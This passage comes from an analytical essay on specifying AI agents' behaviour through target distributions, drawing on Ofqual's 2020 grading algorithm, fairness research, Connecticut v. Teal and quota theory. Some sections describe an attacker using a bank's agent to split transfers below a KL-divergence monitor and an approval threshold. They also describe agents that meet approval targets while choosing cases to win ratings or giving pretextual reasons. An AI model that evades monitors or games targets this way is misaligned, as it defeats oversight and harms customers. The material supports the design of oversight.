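England tried a binding target distribution on a very large scale in 2020, when the usual outside evidence didn't exist. Students there take A levels at about 18, and universities offer them places on condition that they get particular grades. The grades run from A* to E, with U for a fail. In March the government closed schools because of the coronavirus and cancelled the exams. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, then instructed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to keep standards stable. Ofqual's report on its chosen method, *Awarding GCSE, AS,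 A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), quotes his wish that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years".

Ofqual also uses an expected distribution in ordinary years, but to flag results that need explaining. It uses students' results in GCSEs, the exams they took at 16, to predict what share of them should get each grade in a subject. An exam board whose results differ from the prediction by more than a set tolerance has to explain why, and it can cite the quality of the students' work as evidence. In 2020 there were no exam papers to provide that evidence, and the prediction determined the grades.

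For each subject, schools submitted the grade each student would probably have achieved and a ranking of the students from best to worst. The teachers' grades put 37.7% of A-level entries at A or above, compared with 25.2% in 2019, when the share had changed by only about one percentage point from 2018. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Research suggested that teachers rank students more accurately than they predict grades, so for most classes Ofqual used the ranking instead of the grades.

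### How the method graded one school

For each subject in each school, Ofqual calculated the share of students who should get a given grade or better:

predicted share = past share + r × (expected share in 2020 − expected share in 2017–2019)

The past share is what the school's students actually achieved in that subject from 2017 to 2019. Ofqual calculated the two expected shares, one for those earlier students and one for the 2020 students, from a national table showing how students with particular GCSE results did at A level. The factor r is the proportion of students with usable GCSE records, using the lower of the two periods' figures.

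The bracketed term is the case-mix part of the split described earlier. GCSE results define the kinds of case, and the national table plays the role of the old policy. In effect, Ofqual gave every school its own conditional target, adjusted for the ability of its new students.

Ofqual illustrates the method with a school that had 89 students in a subject over the three earlier years and 35 in 2020. The new students had better GCSE results, so the national table predicted that 43.7% of them would get a B or better, compared with 38.3% of the earlier ones. The factor r was 31/35, or 0.89. The school's past share of 42.7% therefore rose to

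42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5

Of 35 students, 47.5% is 16.6, which rounds to 17. The table shows the result for every grade.

| Grade | This grade or better, 2017–2019 | Predicted for 2020 | Ranks of students who got this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6.7% | 7.9% | 1–3 |
| A | 19.1% | 22.4% | 4–8 |
| B | 42.7% | 47.5% | 9–17 |
| C | 74.2% | 79.1% | 18–28 |
| D | 88.8% | 92.3% | 29–32 |
| E | 95.5% | 96.9% | 33–34 |
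| U | 100% | 100% | 35 |

The student in 17th place got a B and the student in 18th place got a C, whatever grades their teachers had submitted. The student in last place failed because four of the school's 89 earlier students had failed. Ofqual then shifted the country's grade boundaries until the totals fitted a national prediction, which moved some students near a boundary up or down.

Small classes were an exception, because no statistical model can reliably predict the grades of a handful of students. *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, by Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, explains that students in groups of fewer than five kept their teachers' grades, while those in groups of five to 15 got a blend of the teachers' grades and the model's. A group's size depended on the sizes of earlier classes as well as the current one.

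Since teachers' grades were generous, this exception favored subjects and schools with small classes. The share of grades at A or above rose by 13.3 percentage points from 2019 in German, where about 70% of schools had very small groups, and by 0.8 points in mathematics. It rose by 4.7 points at independent (fee-charging) schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. The Economics Observatory notes that independent schools entered an average of 64 students for A levels in 2019, while sixth-form colleges entered an average of 685.

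### Schools and students the method failed

Students received their results on August 13. Ofqual had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most of the lowered grades fell by one step, and 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more. Students usually take three subjects, so their losses could add up, and Noden and colleagues found that 10.3% of students lost at least three grades in total.

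A lowered grade was not necessarily wrong, since many teachers had been too optimistic. The method was more clearly at fault where a school had changed. Suppose 20% of a school's students got an A or better in 2017, 25% in 2018 and 30% in 2019, with classes of equal size. The school's target for 2020 would be the three-year average of 25%, which is lower than its 2019 result. Paulden (2020), in *A cutting re-mark*, an article in the Royal Statistical Society's magazine, calls such schools "doubly punished", because the method did not account for their progress and also pulled them back toward their older results.

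Ofqual considered projecting each school's trend forward but decided against it. An earlier analysis of GCSE results had found that only 0.8% of schools improved by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016, so projecting trends would have produced many wrong predictions. This is a good reason not to assume that a school will keep improving, but it doesn't justify using an old average for a school that has already improved.

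Paulden also found a flaw in the correction for GCSE results. He imagines a school whose students typically do one grade better at A level than the national table predicts from their GCSE results. They used to average a C when the table predicted a D. In 2020 the school has stronger students, for whom the table predicts a C, so the school could reasonably expect a B. But the correction uses the national table instead of the school's own record, so it adds students at the grades where an average school would have gained them. The school's advantage shrinks from a full grade to 0.65 of a grade. In terms of the earlier formula, Ofqual calculated the case-mix part with the wrong policy.

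The method could also rule out top grades for very able students in ordinary schools. It placed each student at a percentile, calculated as (rank − 0.5) divided by the size of the class. The Economics Observatory gives the example of a class of 20 with a predicted A* share of 1%. The best student is at 2.5%, which is outside the top 1%, so nobody in the class can get an A*, however good they are.

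Ofqual's *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* (2020), a later review of such cases, describes a real student who was top of a class of 20, with GCSE results more than three standard deviations above the class average. The teachers had predicted an A*. They had not been generous, since their grades for the class as a whole were almost exactly as high as the model's. The student still got an A, which Ofqual judged was probably unfair.

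Rounding could also do harm at the bottom of a class. FFT Education Datalab (2020) examined the results of a school with 27 students in one subject. Nobody there had failed the subject between 2017 and 2019, but the correction for weaker GCSE results produced a predicted failure rate of 2.3%, or 0.6 of a student, and one student received a U (a fail). The same correction cut the school's expected share of A* grades from 12.5% to 5.71%, and the school received one A*.

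### Why Ofqual could not find the errors in advance

Before the results came out, Ofqual tried to identify exceptional students whose grades the model might have got wrong. It looked for those whose GCSE results or teachers' grades were far above the rest of the class, who ranked in the top two, and whose grade the model had changed. The searches flagged between 0.3% and 0.4% of entries, but Ofqual decided this method was too unreliable to use.

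Its review explains why with an example much like that of the two insurers. Two students have the same excellent GCSE results, the same place at the top of the ranking and the same A* from their teachers, and the model gives both of them an A. In an exam, one would have achieved an A* and the other an A, so the model is wrong about one of them, but nothing in the data distinguishes the two.

The same was true of whole schools. At one school, 48.5% of biology students got an A or better from 2017 to 2019, and in 2020 the teachers gave every student an A or better. The school might have improved greatly, or its teachers might have been far too generous. Ofqual concluded that statistics could not distinguish a real jump of this kind from an implausible one. In a normal year, exam results would have shown which it was within weeks.

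### Ofqual's defense

Ofqual argued that using the teachers' grades would have been unfair too. Some schools had been much more generous than others, and there had been no time to train teachers to a common standard. A student whose teachers were strict could have lost a university place to a weaker student whose teachers were lenient. Higher grades in 2020 would also have disadvantaged students from 2019 and 2021 who competed for the same places and jobs.

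Ofqual also defended the model's accuracy. In tests on the 2019 results that left out groups of fewer than ten, the model came within one grade of the actual result for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual considered this broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary marking. But it had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it ranked the students by the grades they had actually achieved. Paulden objects that this gave the model information it would not have in 2020 and inflated the test results. Ofqual acknowledges in its report that the comparison assumes the rankings are correct.

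The evidence on bias mostly supports Ofqual. Noden and colleagues compared students in similar schools and subjects and found no evidence that poorer students were more likely to lose three or more grades. Women and Asian students were slightly more likely to lose that many. At a typical school, the estimated risk was 15.7% for a white woman and 14.5% for a white man. These comparisons don't cover the advantage some schools gained from small classes, and background data were missing for more than 40% of students at independent schools and sixth-form colleges.

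Ofqual also pointed out that exam results regularly differ from teachers' estimates. Its review cites Dhillon's 2005 study of A levels, in which 8.8% of results were at least two grades away from the teacher's estimate, more than twice the share of grades the model moved that far in 2020. But Ofqual accepted that people tolerate such differences in a normal year because the student has sat the exam. In 2020 a student could lose a grade because of how other students at the school had done in earlier years.

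This defense is strongest on the national total. Without some correction, teachers' grades would have put the share at A or above more than 12 percentage points above the 2019 level. But Williamson had asked for a similar distribution across the country, and that can stay stable while some schools improve and others decline. By fixing a distribution for each school, Ofqual corrected for differences in teachers' generosity but also suppressed real changes in schools' relative performance.

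### Appeals and withdrawal

Ofqual had planned to deal with the remaining errors through appeals. Its *Fairness in awarding* (2020), a blog post from the week before the results, explained that a school could appeal if its past results were a poor guide to 2020. For example, a boys' school might have started admitting girls, or a student might be much more able than anyone the school had taught before. Students could not challenge their teachers' judgment themselves, because Ofqual thought nobody was better placed to make it.

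This review would have let people approve a revised target using outside evidence that the model lacked. But it would have come after the model's grades had gone out. A student who missed a university's conditions on August 13 could lose the place while the school was still preparing its case, and popular courses were filling up.

The appeals never took place. After four days of protest, Ofqual announced on August 17 that every student would receive the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's. The same rule applied to GCSE results, which came out the following week. The share of A-level grades at A or above was therefore at least 37.7%, and the distribution no longer resembled that of earlier years.

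Ofqual published the model's code that autumn, and its *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) promised researchers access to more of the data. Ofqual had also arranged autumn exams for students who wanted to improve their grades, and the results could have shown how often the model had been right. But few students had a reason to take the exams once they had the higher of their two grades. Examiners also set the autumn grade boundaries to match the generous summer results, so even the results of students who did take the exams were not a fair comparison.

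## Matching the target while deciding individual cases wrongly

England's 2020 method could give a school the right number of A grades and still give them to the wrong students. Any agent with a target distribution can fail in the same way, even if the target is exactly right and up to date. In the insurance example, 7,500 of the month's 10,000 claims are valid, so an agent that approves any 7,500 claims meets the 75% target.

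### How many decisions can be wrong

Let p be the share of claims that deserve approval, and suppose the agent approves exactly that share. Let u be the share of all claims that it wrongly approves, and v the share that it wrongly denies. Its approvals consist of the valid claims, minus those it wrongly denies, plus the invalid ones it wrongly approves:

p − v + u = p

So u equals v, and every wrong denial comes with a wrong approval. The agent can't wrongly approve more than the 1 − p of claims that are invalid, or wrongly deny more than the p that are valid. Neither error can exceed the smaller of these two shares, so

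u + v ≤ 2 min(p, 1 − p)

With p at 75%, the agent can be wrong on up to 50% of claims. This happens if it approves all 2,500 invalid claims and only 5,000 of the 7,500 valid ones. A tolerance of two points raises the maximum to 52%, because the agent can then deny another 200 valid claims.

When nearly all cases deserve the same decision, an agent that matches the target distribution can decide only a small share of cases wrongly, but that small share can be misleading. If 100 of 10,000 claims should go to the fraud team and the agent refers 100, it can be wrong on at most 200 claims, or 2%. But all 100 customers it refers could be honest, and it could miss all 100 fraudsters.

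Conditional targets lower the maximum share of claims an agent can decide wrongly while still matching the target. The table compares this worst case with an agent that never reads the files and approves claims at random at the target rate p. On average, that agent decides a fraction 2p(1 − p) of the claims wrongly.

| Target | Most decisions that can be wrong | Wrong decisions if the agent approves at random |
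|---|---|---|
| 85% of 8,000 simple claims | 2,400 | 2,040 |
| 35% of 2,000 complex claims | 1,400 | 910 |
| Both of these targets together | 3,800 (38%) | 2,950 (29.5%) |
| 75% of all 10,000 claims | 5,000 (50%) | 3,750 (37.5%) |

Dividing the claims further doesn't always help. Suppose half of the simple claims are for phones and half are for bicycles, and 95% of the phone claims and 75% of the bicycle claims are valid. The agent can be wrong on up to 10% of the phone claims and 50% of the bicycle claims, which averages 30%, the same as for simple claims as a whole. The bound falls only when the division separates kinds of claims that mostly deserve approval from those that mostly deserve denial, as the division into simple and complex does.

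The bound reaches zero only when every kind of claim has a right approval rate of 0% or 100%. The target is then a list of rules for which kinds of claim to always approve and which to always deny, but the insurer chose a distribution because nobody could write that list. A good agent may still decide every claim correctly under a loose target, but the target doesn't guarantee it.

### What a match and a mismatch reveal

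Researchers in *quantification*, a branch of machine learning that estimates how common something is, have long separated these two kinds of accuracy. Sebastiani (2018), in *Evaluation Measures for Quantification*, explains that accuracy on single cases depends roughly on the sum of the two kinds of error (u + v in the notation above), while accuracy on shares depends on their difference (|u − v|).

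An agent can match its target distribution while deciding many individual cases wrongly, or miss the target while deciding most cases correctly. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) gives the example of a program that looks for solar panels on the roofs of 10,000 houses, 1,000 of which have them. It recognizes 98% of the roofs with panels and 97% of those without. The program is wrong about only 290 houses, but 270 of those mistakes are false alarms and 20 are misses, so it reports panels on 1,250 roofs. That is 12.5% of the houses, which would fail a target of 10% with a tolerance of two percentage points. An insurer's agent that decides half of all claims wrongly could still meet its target approval rate if its wrong approvals and wrong denials were about equal in number.

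If the target is right, the share of cases an agent decides wrongly is at least as large as the gap between its approval rate and the target. An agent that approves 70% of claims when 75% are valid must have decided at least 5% of all claims wrongly. Matching the target isn't similar evidence that the decisions are right, because wrong approvals and wrong denials can offset each other in the approval rate.

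### How the errors arise

The simplest cause is carelessness. An agent that can't judge complex claims could approve 35% of them at random, or approve claims until it reaches the monthly total and deny the rest. It could do either without intending to treat any customer unfairly.

An agent can also choose its approvals to serve some other purpose. If the insurer rewards it for customer ratings, it could favor customers who are likely to leave a review, because the total limits only how many claims it approves.

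Errors can also offset one another, sometimes because someone tries to fix the agent. Suppose a fault makes the agent deny 500 valid claims that came with handwritten receipts, and its approval rate falls from its 75% target to 70%. The insurer notices the drop but doesn't find the fault, so it loosens the agent's general standard until the rate returns to 75%. The agent now approves 500 of the 3,000 claims it had denied. If it picks them without regard to merit, about 83 are valid and 417 are invalid. The agent matches its target again, but it now makes about 833 mistakes instead of 500, half of them wrong denials and half wrong approvals.

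Such errors cancel out only for a particular mix of cases. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) describes an imperfect program that counts 1,000 positive cases correctly because its errors cancel, and warns that this happens only under specific conditions. Suppose the insurer's agent wrongly denies 10% of valid claims and wrongly approves 30% of invalid ones. If 75% of 10,000 claims are valid, it makes 750 mistakes of each kind and approves exactly 75%. If the valid share falls to 65%, it makes 650 wrong denials and 1,050 wrong approvals, so it approves 69%. An insurer that knows the rate should now be 65% can see that something is wrong, but the agent was already making both kinds of mistakes before the mix changed.

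Finally, an agent can produce the right shares for the wrong reasons. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of a lender whose approval rate stays the same while its reasons change. Suppose most fraudulent claims happen to come with scanned receipts, and the agent denies claims because the receipt is scanned. Its decisions may be nearly all correct, so few errors count toward the bound. But when honest customers start scanning their receipts, it will deny their claims too.

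### Choosing the wrong members of a group

Many fairness tests use target distributions. *Statistical parity* requires a decision-maker to approve the same share of each group, such as men and women, so it is a conditional target with the same rate for every group. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) accept in *Fairness Through Awareness* that parity can be useful, because it stops a decision-maker from using some other fact as a substitute for group membership. But they give three examples in which a decision-maker satisfies parity and still treats individuals unfairly.

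In one example, the most talented members of a minority study science and engineering while the less talented go into finance, and the reverse is true in the rest of the population. An employer that looks for talent among people in finance will hire the less talented members of the minority, even if it hires the same share of each group. It makes this mistake because it ignores which group people belong to.

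In another example, an employer that wants to discriminate could deliberately accept unqualified members of a group, wait for them to fail, and use their record to justify rejecting the group in future. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and add that a careless employer can create the same bad record by picking members at random. They also describe firms that, under pressure from audits, interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones.

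The same thing could happen in the district from the earlier example, which files 800 complex claims a month, 280 of them valid. An agent could meet the 35% target by approving 280 of the 520 invalid claims and denying every valid one. When investigators later check the approved claims, they find that all of them were invalid, which seems to give the insurer good reason to lower the district's target. Insurers rarely investigate denied claims, so nobody discovers that 280 of them were valid.

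In the remaining example, an advertiser shows a product to members of one group who are likely to want it and to members of another who are not. Both groups see the advertisement equally often, so parity holds regardless of which members were chosen, but nearly everyone who clicks belongs to the first group.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show that measuring more than one characteristic doesn't solve this problem. They imagine a population divided equally by race and sex, in which a program approves every Black man and every white woman but rejects every Black woman and every white man. The program approves 50% of each race and 50% of each sex. They found similar, though less extreme, violations when they applied standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later evidence that common fairness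 methods often meet targets for single characteristics but miss them for combinations.

### Five transfers of $4,800

A set of decisions can also be harmful even when each one looks acceptable and their overall distribution looks normal. Marín and Chaudhary describe an attacker who uses a bank's agent to send five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination within 30 minutes. Any transfer of $5,000 or more needs a second person's approval, so the attacker splits $24,000 into amounts that avoid the check.

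Before the attack, the agent had performed 100 operations: 70 balance checks, 20 transfers and 10 changes to accounts. The monitor compares the agent's mix of operations with this baseline and raises an alarm when the KL divergence exceeds 0.085 bits. After all five transfers, the divergence is only about 0.002 bits, roughly a fortieth of the threshold, because transfers were already common and five more barely change the mix.

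A rule about sequences catches the attack. It applies when at least three transfers to one destination are each below the $5,000 limit but together reach or exceed it. In the example, the rule blocks the fifth transfer, after $19,200 has gone out. The third transfer would have met the rule's conditions, so an earlier check could have limited the loss to $9,600.

Marín and Chaudhary obtained this result by putting assumed numbers into their own equations, not by experiment, and they report no measured rates of detection or false alarms. The monitor misses the attack because it counts types of operation but not amounts or destinations. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that an attacker who knows the categories could exploit this. A monitor that counted transfers by destination might have detected the attack, but it would have needed many more categories and much more data.

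They also describe the opposite case, in which rules about single decisions miss a problem that comparing the right shares reveals. An agent screens 500 loan applications, 12% of them from a minority group. At first it blocks 12% of applications from each group. By the end, it blocks 38% of those from the minority and still 12% of the rest. No single decision breaks a rule, and the divergence in the overall mix of decisions hardly changes. The difference between the two groups' block rates would become statistically significant after about 408 applications.

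### *Connecticut v. Teal*

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a fair overall result can excuse an unfair step in the process. The case began with Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of Connecticut's Department of Income Maintenance. The state had provisionally promoted them to supervisor, and they had done the job for almost two years. To keep it, they first had to pass a written test, which 329 candidates took in December 1978.

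The state set the pass mark at 65, apparently to reduce the gap between Black and white candidates. Even so, only 54.2% of Black candidates passed (26 of 48), compared with 79.5% of white candidates (206 of 259). The Black pass rate was 68% of the white rate, and federal guidelines generally treated a ratio below 80% as evidence of an adverse effect. The four employees failed and were no longer considered, however well they had done the job.

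They sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employment discrimination, arguing that the test disproportionately excluded Black candidates and was unrelated to the job. About a month before the trial, the state promoted people from the list of those who had passed. It considered past performance, supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. It also used what the appeals court called an affirmative-action program, a description the state disputed.

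| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) |
| Promoted | 11 | 35 |
| Promoted, as a share of those who took the test | 22.9% | 13.5% |
| Promoted, as a share of those who passed | 42% | 17% |

The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defense because the process as a whole had favored Black candidates. The trial court agreed, but the appeals court did not, and the Supreme Court upheld the appeals court five to four.

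Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII forbids practices that deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of race, and that its main purpose is to protect the individual employee rather than the group. The state could not justify its treatment of Teal by pointing to the other Black employees it had promoted. Brennan cited an earlier case about a company that refused to hire women with preschool children. Women made up 75% to 80% of the people the company hired for the job, but the Court still found that the rule violated the law unless the job genuinely required it.

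The Court left open whether the test was lawful, and the state could still try to show that it measured skills a supervisor needs. Brennan also accepted that a balanced workforce can be relevant to whether an employer meant to discriminate.

Justice Lewis Powell's dissent makes a serious case for judging the whole result. He agreed that Title VII protects individuals, but Teal and her colleagues had not tried to prove that anyone treated them differently because of their race. They had relied on group statistics about the test, so he thought the employer should be able to respond with group statistics about the whole process. Those statistics showed that the process did not disadvantage Black candidates overall, and in his view a claim of unequal effects fails without a disadvantage in the final result.

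Powell also worried that employers might have to abandon tests or pay for expensive studies to prove that the tests were related to the job. He feared that state and local governments with little money might adopt hiring quotas, which would be unfair to individuals of every race. He pointed out that an employer could avoid the ruling by combining the test with other factors in a single decision. Connecticut could then have promoted far fewer Black candidates without liability. If it had promoted the same share of both groups, about seven Black candidates would have become supervisors instead of 11.

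Powell was right that group totals matter to the people who benefit from them, and the ruling gave employers some reason to hide a bad test inside a larger process. But his approach doesn't help someone excluded by an irrelevant test. The 22 Black candidates who failed had no chance of promotion, and the higher promotion rate among those who passed didn't change that. An agent that matches its target by compensating later for a bad step leaves some customers in the same position. Title VII doesn't apply to insurance claims, but an insurer whose agent denies valid claims because the receipts are handwritten can't correct that by being generous to other customers.

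The law behind the decision is now in dispute. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argues in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that unequal effects should lead to liability only when they strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Employers would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Like Powell, the office fears that the existing approach pushes employers toward decisions based on race. Its reading would still require plaintiffs to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity, so it too considers more than the totals.

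HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the opinion does not eliminate liability for unequal effects, though it may change what the federal government enforces. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, defends the older approach. She argues that the law should require an AI system that screens applicants, like any other test, to measure what the job requires.

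### Finer targets

An insurer can reduce the room for error by setting targets for more kinds of claims or customers. Measuring each rate separately takes much more data, though, and the extra targets may not lower the bound at all, as the phone and bicycle example shows.

Checking every group also becomes hard. With ten yes-or-no facts about each customer, combinations of them define more than a thousand groups. Kearns and colleagues show that finding out whether a program treats any of a large family of groups unfairly is as hard as a well-known problem in learning theory, finding a rule of a given form that predicts some labels better than guessing. The two are connected because an auditor who finds a group with unusually many denials has found a rule that predicts denials. No known method solves the learning problem quickly in every case, even for simple kinds of rules.

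Ordinary machine learning often works well enough in practice. Kearns and colleagues paired a learner, which proposes a decision rule, with an auditor, which searches for the group that the rule treats worst. The learner then adjusts the rule, and the auditor searches again. On a data set about communities and crime, this produced programs with similar error rates across a very large family of groups defined by 18 characteristics. An insurer could use such an auditor to search for badly treated groups that nobody had thought to list.

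But no one can require fairness for every possible group, because any agent that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it was wrong about. The insurer can identify that group only afterward, so somebody has to decide in advance which groups the requirement covers.

### Treating similar cases alike

Dwork and colleagues propose a requirement that applies to pairs of individuals instead of groups. It needs a distance d(x, y) between 0 and 1 that measures how different two cases are for the purpose of the decision. If M(x) is the agent's distribution of decisions in case x, and D is total variation, the agent must satisfy

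D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of cases. If two claims are 0.05 apart, their probabilities of approval can differ by at most five percentage points. Among all the policies that meet this condition, the decision-maker can choose the one that best serves its own goals, and a standard optimization method can find it.

Requiring similar decisions for similar cases prevents an agent from denying a valid claim while approving a nearly identical one. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) illustrates this with a small hiring example. Men and women have the same acceptance rate of 33%, but applying the requirement reveals that some similar applicants get different treatment.

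However, consistency doesn't make decisions correct. An agent that approves every claim with 75% probability treats all claims alike, so it satisfies the condition. It also meets the overall target on average, but it is wrong on 37.5% of claims. The condition has to be combined with some reason for the agent to get decisions right.

It can also force the agent to decide borderline cases by lottery. A series of 21 claims might run from clearly valid to clearly invalid, with each claim 0.05 away from the next. An agent that approves the first and denies the last has to lower the probability of approval by five points at each step, so it approves the middle claim half of the time. A fixed cutoff would break the condition because it would give opposite decisions to two very similar claims. Many customers would find a cutoff easier to accept than a lottery, and language models are bad at making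 random choices with stated probabilities.

The greatest difficulty is defining the distance. Dwork and colleagues call its availability one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They suggest that a regulator or civil rights organization could set it, and that it should be public. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that what counts as similar in one context may not in another. It also notes that the method compares only similar individuals, so it doesn't protect someone whose case resembles nobody else's. To specify exactly how alike any two claims are, the insurer would have to write down much of what its examiners know.

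Treating similar cases alike can also conflict with a target. Suppose one district files only complex claims and another files mostly simple ones, and the insurer must approve the same share in both. It has to approve the first district's complex claims about as often as the second district's simple ones. To treat similar claims alike, it must then approve the second district's complex claims just as often, so it ends up treating nearly all claims the same. Dwork and colleagues suggest a compromise that keeps the equal shares and treats similar members of the same group alike, but allows some differences between similar members of different groups.

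Collier's test compares two files that differ only in something irrelevant. This version takes less work and avoids most of these problems, because it requires agreement only on what is irrelevant, not on a distance between every pair of claims. But it catches only the effects of irrelevant differences that someone thinks to vary.

### Recorded reasons

The insurer can require its agent to record which facts and policy clause led to each decision. This is the most direct way to catch an agent that reaches the right shares for the wrong reasons. It would also have helped with the handwritten receipts, because a reviewer who saw the same odd reason in 500 denials could have found the fault instead of loosening the general standard.

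The record is useful only if the agent decided for the reasons it gave. The insurer can test this by changing a fact cited in one of those reasons. If the agent's stated reason for denying a claim was a missing receipt, the insurer can add a receipt and run the claim again. If the agent still denies the claim, the stated reason was at best incomplete. Each test takes at least one extra run, and someone has to produce a realistic altered file.

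A good reason for one decision also doesn't rule out unfair treatment overall. Dwork and colleagues imagine a bank that rejects members of a minority and defends itself by pointing to a better-qualified applicant from the majority whom it also rejected. The bank could answer every complaint this way by giving up one good customer. An agent could similarly cite a real but trivial defect in each claim it wants to deny while ignoring the same defect in others. A reviewer can detect this only by comparing the denied claims with approved claims that have the same defect.

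### Reviewing a sample of decisions

Finer targets, consistency and recorded reasons do not show whether a particular decision was right. To find out, the insurer needs examiners to decide some claims again without seeing the agent's answers. If they review 400 random claims and disagree with the agent on 10%, the margin of error is about three points. A perfect match with the target is far less informative about wrong decisions, because it is compatible with any error rate from zero to 50%.

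At half an hour per claim, examiners need 200 hours a month to review 400 claims. Reviewing all 10,000 would take 5,000 hours and make the agent largely pointless. Reviewing a sample measures the error rate but leaves most of the errors uncorrected. If the agent decides 1,000 claims wrongly, a review of 4% of claims will find about 40 of them. Very rare errors will probably not appear in the sample.

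The examiners make mistakes too. If they are wrong on 5% of claims, they will disagree with a perfect agent 5% of the time, so a second examiner should look at each disagreement. The examiners will also miss any bias they share with the agent.

Correcting errors can also make the agent miss its target. In the example of the handwritten receipts, the agent approved exactly 75% of claims while making about 417 wrong denials and 417 wrong approvals. Suppose the insurer finds and pays all the wrongly denied claims but can't recover the money it paid on the wrongly approved ones. This halves the number of errors but raises the approval rate to 79.2%, which is outside the tolerance.

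## When a fixed distribution removes an agent's reason to cheat

An agent can meet the 75% target while deciding up to half of its claims wrongly, but it may have no reason to do so. Economists study this as a delegation problem, in which a *principal*, such as an insurer, relies on an agent that knows more about each case and may want something different. The strongest theoretical argument for specifying behavior by a distribution comes from their work on quotas. A quota is a binding overall target under which the agent can choose only which case gets which decision.

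### How a quota cancels a bias

Suppose the insurer gains one point when its agent approves a valid claim, loses one when it approves an invalid claim, and gets nothing when it denies a claim. Training has rewarded the agent for pleasing customers, so it acts as if it valued the insurer's points plus a bonus of two points for every approval. Approving an invalid claim is worth −1 + 2 = 1 point to the agent and denying it is worth nothing, so the agent approves all 10,000 claims, including the 2,500 invalid ones.

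Now the insurer requires exactly 7,500 approvals. The agent's bonuses total 15,000 points no matter which claims it approves, so it can raise its total only by earning more of the insurer's points. If it has approved an invalid claim and denied a valid one, swapping the two decisions gains it two points, so it scores highest by approving the 7,500 valid claims.

The insurer doesn't need to know the size or direction of the bias. An agent that lost two points for every approval would deny every claim if there were no quota, but under the quota it would approve the same 7,500.

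The quota has to be exact. If the insurer accepts any rate from 73% to 77%, the agent with the bonus will approve 7,700 claims, 200 of them invalid. The agent also has to care about the insurer's points at least a little, because the quota alone gives it no reason to prefer valid claims. If it values only the number of approvals, every way of filling the quota is equally good to it, so it might choose claims at random.

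### Limiting what people can claim

The best-known result of this kind concerns people who exaggerate. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2004; published in 2007) describes two people voting on a proposal. Each supports or opposes it, either strongly or mildly. When they disagree, the decision should favor whoever cares more, but both will claim to care strongly if asked.

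Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore link two proposals and require each person to claim strong feelings about exactly one. A person who exaggerates about one proposal now gives up influence over the other. When the two people disagree and one cares more, ordinary voting with a coin flip for ties gives the wrong result half the time. Linking the votes reduces this to a quarter.

With many proposals, each person's reports must match the known frequencies of their preferences. Someone who feels strongly about half of all proposals on average has to report strong feelings about exactly half. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that there is an equilibrium, a set of strategies that nobody gains by abandoning alone, in which people are as truthful as this rule allows. In this equilibrium, the chance of a wrong decision on any one proposal approaches zero as the number of proposals grows. In every other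 equilibrium, people's average benefits approach the same level as in this one.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The decisions are independent copies of the same problem.
- The designer knows how often each preference occurs.
- A person's total benefit is the sum of the benefits from each decision.
- The intended decision rule is efficient, meaning that no other rule would make one participant better off on average without making another worse off.

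A fixed quota forces even honest people to make some false reports. If people must report strong feelings about exactly 50 of 100 proposals, someone who feels strongly about 52 must understate two. The definition of approximate truthfulness in Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) allowed too few of these false reports. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) loosens the bound and shows that the share of false reports still vanishes as the number of proposals grows, so the theorem still holds.

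With three or more participants, limiting each person's reports isn't enough. In an example about public projects, each participant has to claim to value two-thirds of the projects, and all but one claim the same two-thirds. The remaining participant has to pay alone for any other project, so only eight-ninths of the projects go ahead when nearly all should. Jackson and Sonnenschein solve this by testing whether participants' reports match each other suspiciously well and replacing those that do with random ones.

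The efficiency assumption concerns the people who make the reports, so it doesn't cover an insurer that wants decisions to serve its own interests. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, give a condition that does. For an agent that should approve valid claims and deny invalid ones, it is

u(approve, valid) − u(deny, valid) ≥ u(approve, invalid) − u(deny, invalid)

where u is the agent's own utility. The agent may want to approve every claim, as long as it gains at least as much from approving a valid one as an invalid one. The agent with the two-point bonus gains three points from a valid claim and one from an invalid claim, so it satisfies the condition.

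The general version, called *cyclical monotonicity*, requires that an agent can't gain by shuffling its reports among the cases. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that, with enough cases, quotas can produce the intended decisions if and only if this condition holds. If it fails, no other way of linking the decisions works either, even with payments to the agent.

### The best guarantee against an unknown bias

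A quota that works may not be the best scheme available. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel 2011, published 2014) examines what a principal should do when it doesn't know the agent's preferences. In its example, a school asks a teacher to grade a class. Both agree that better students should get higher grades, but the teacher may be too generous, too strict, or inclined to give too many A's and too many failing grades. The school wants the scheme that gives the best result with the worst possible teacher. Economists call such a scheme *max-min optimal*.

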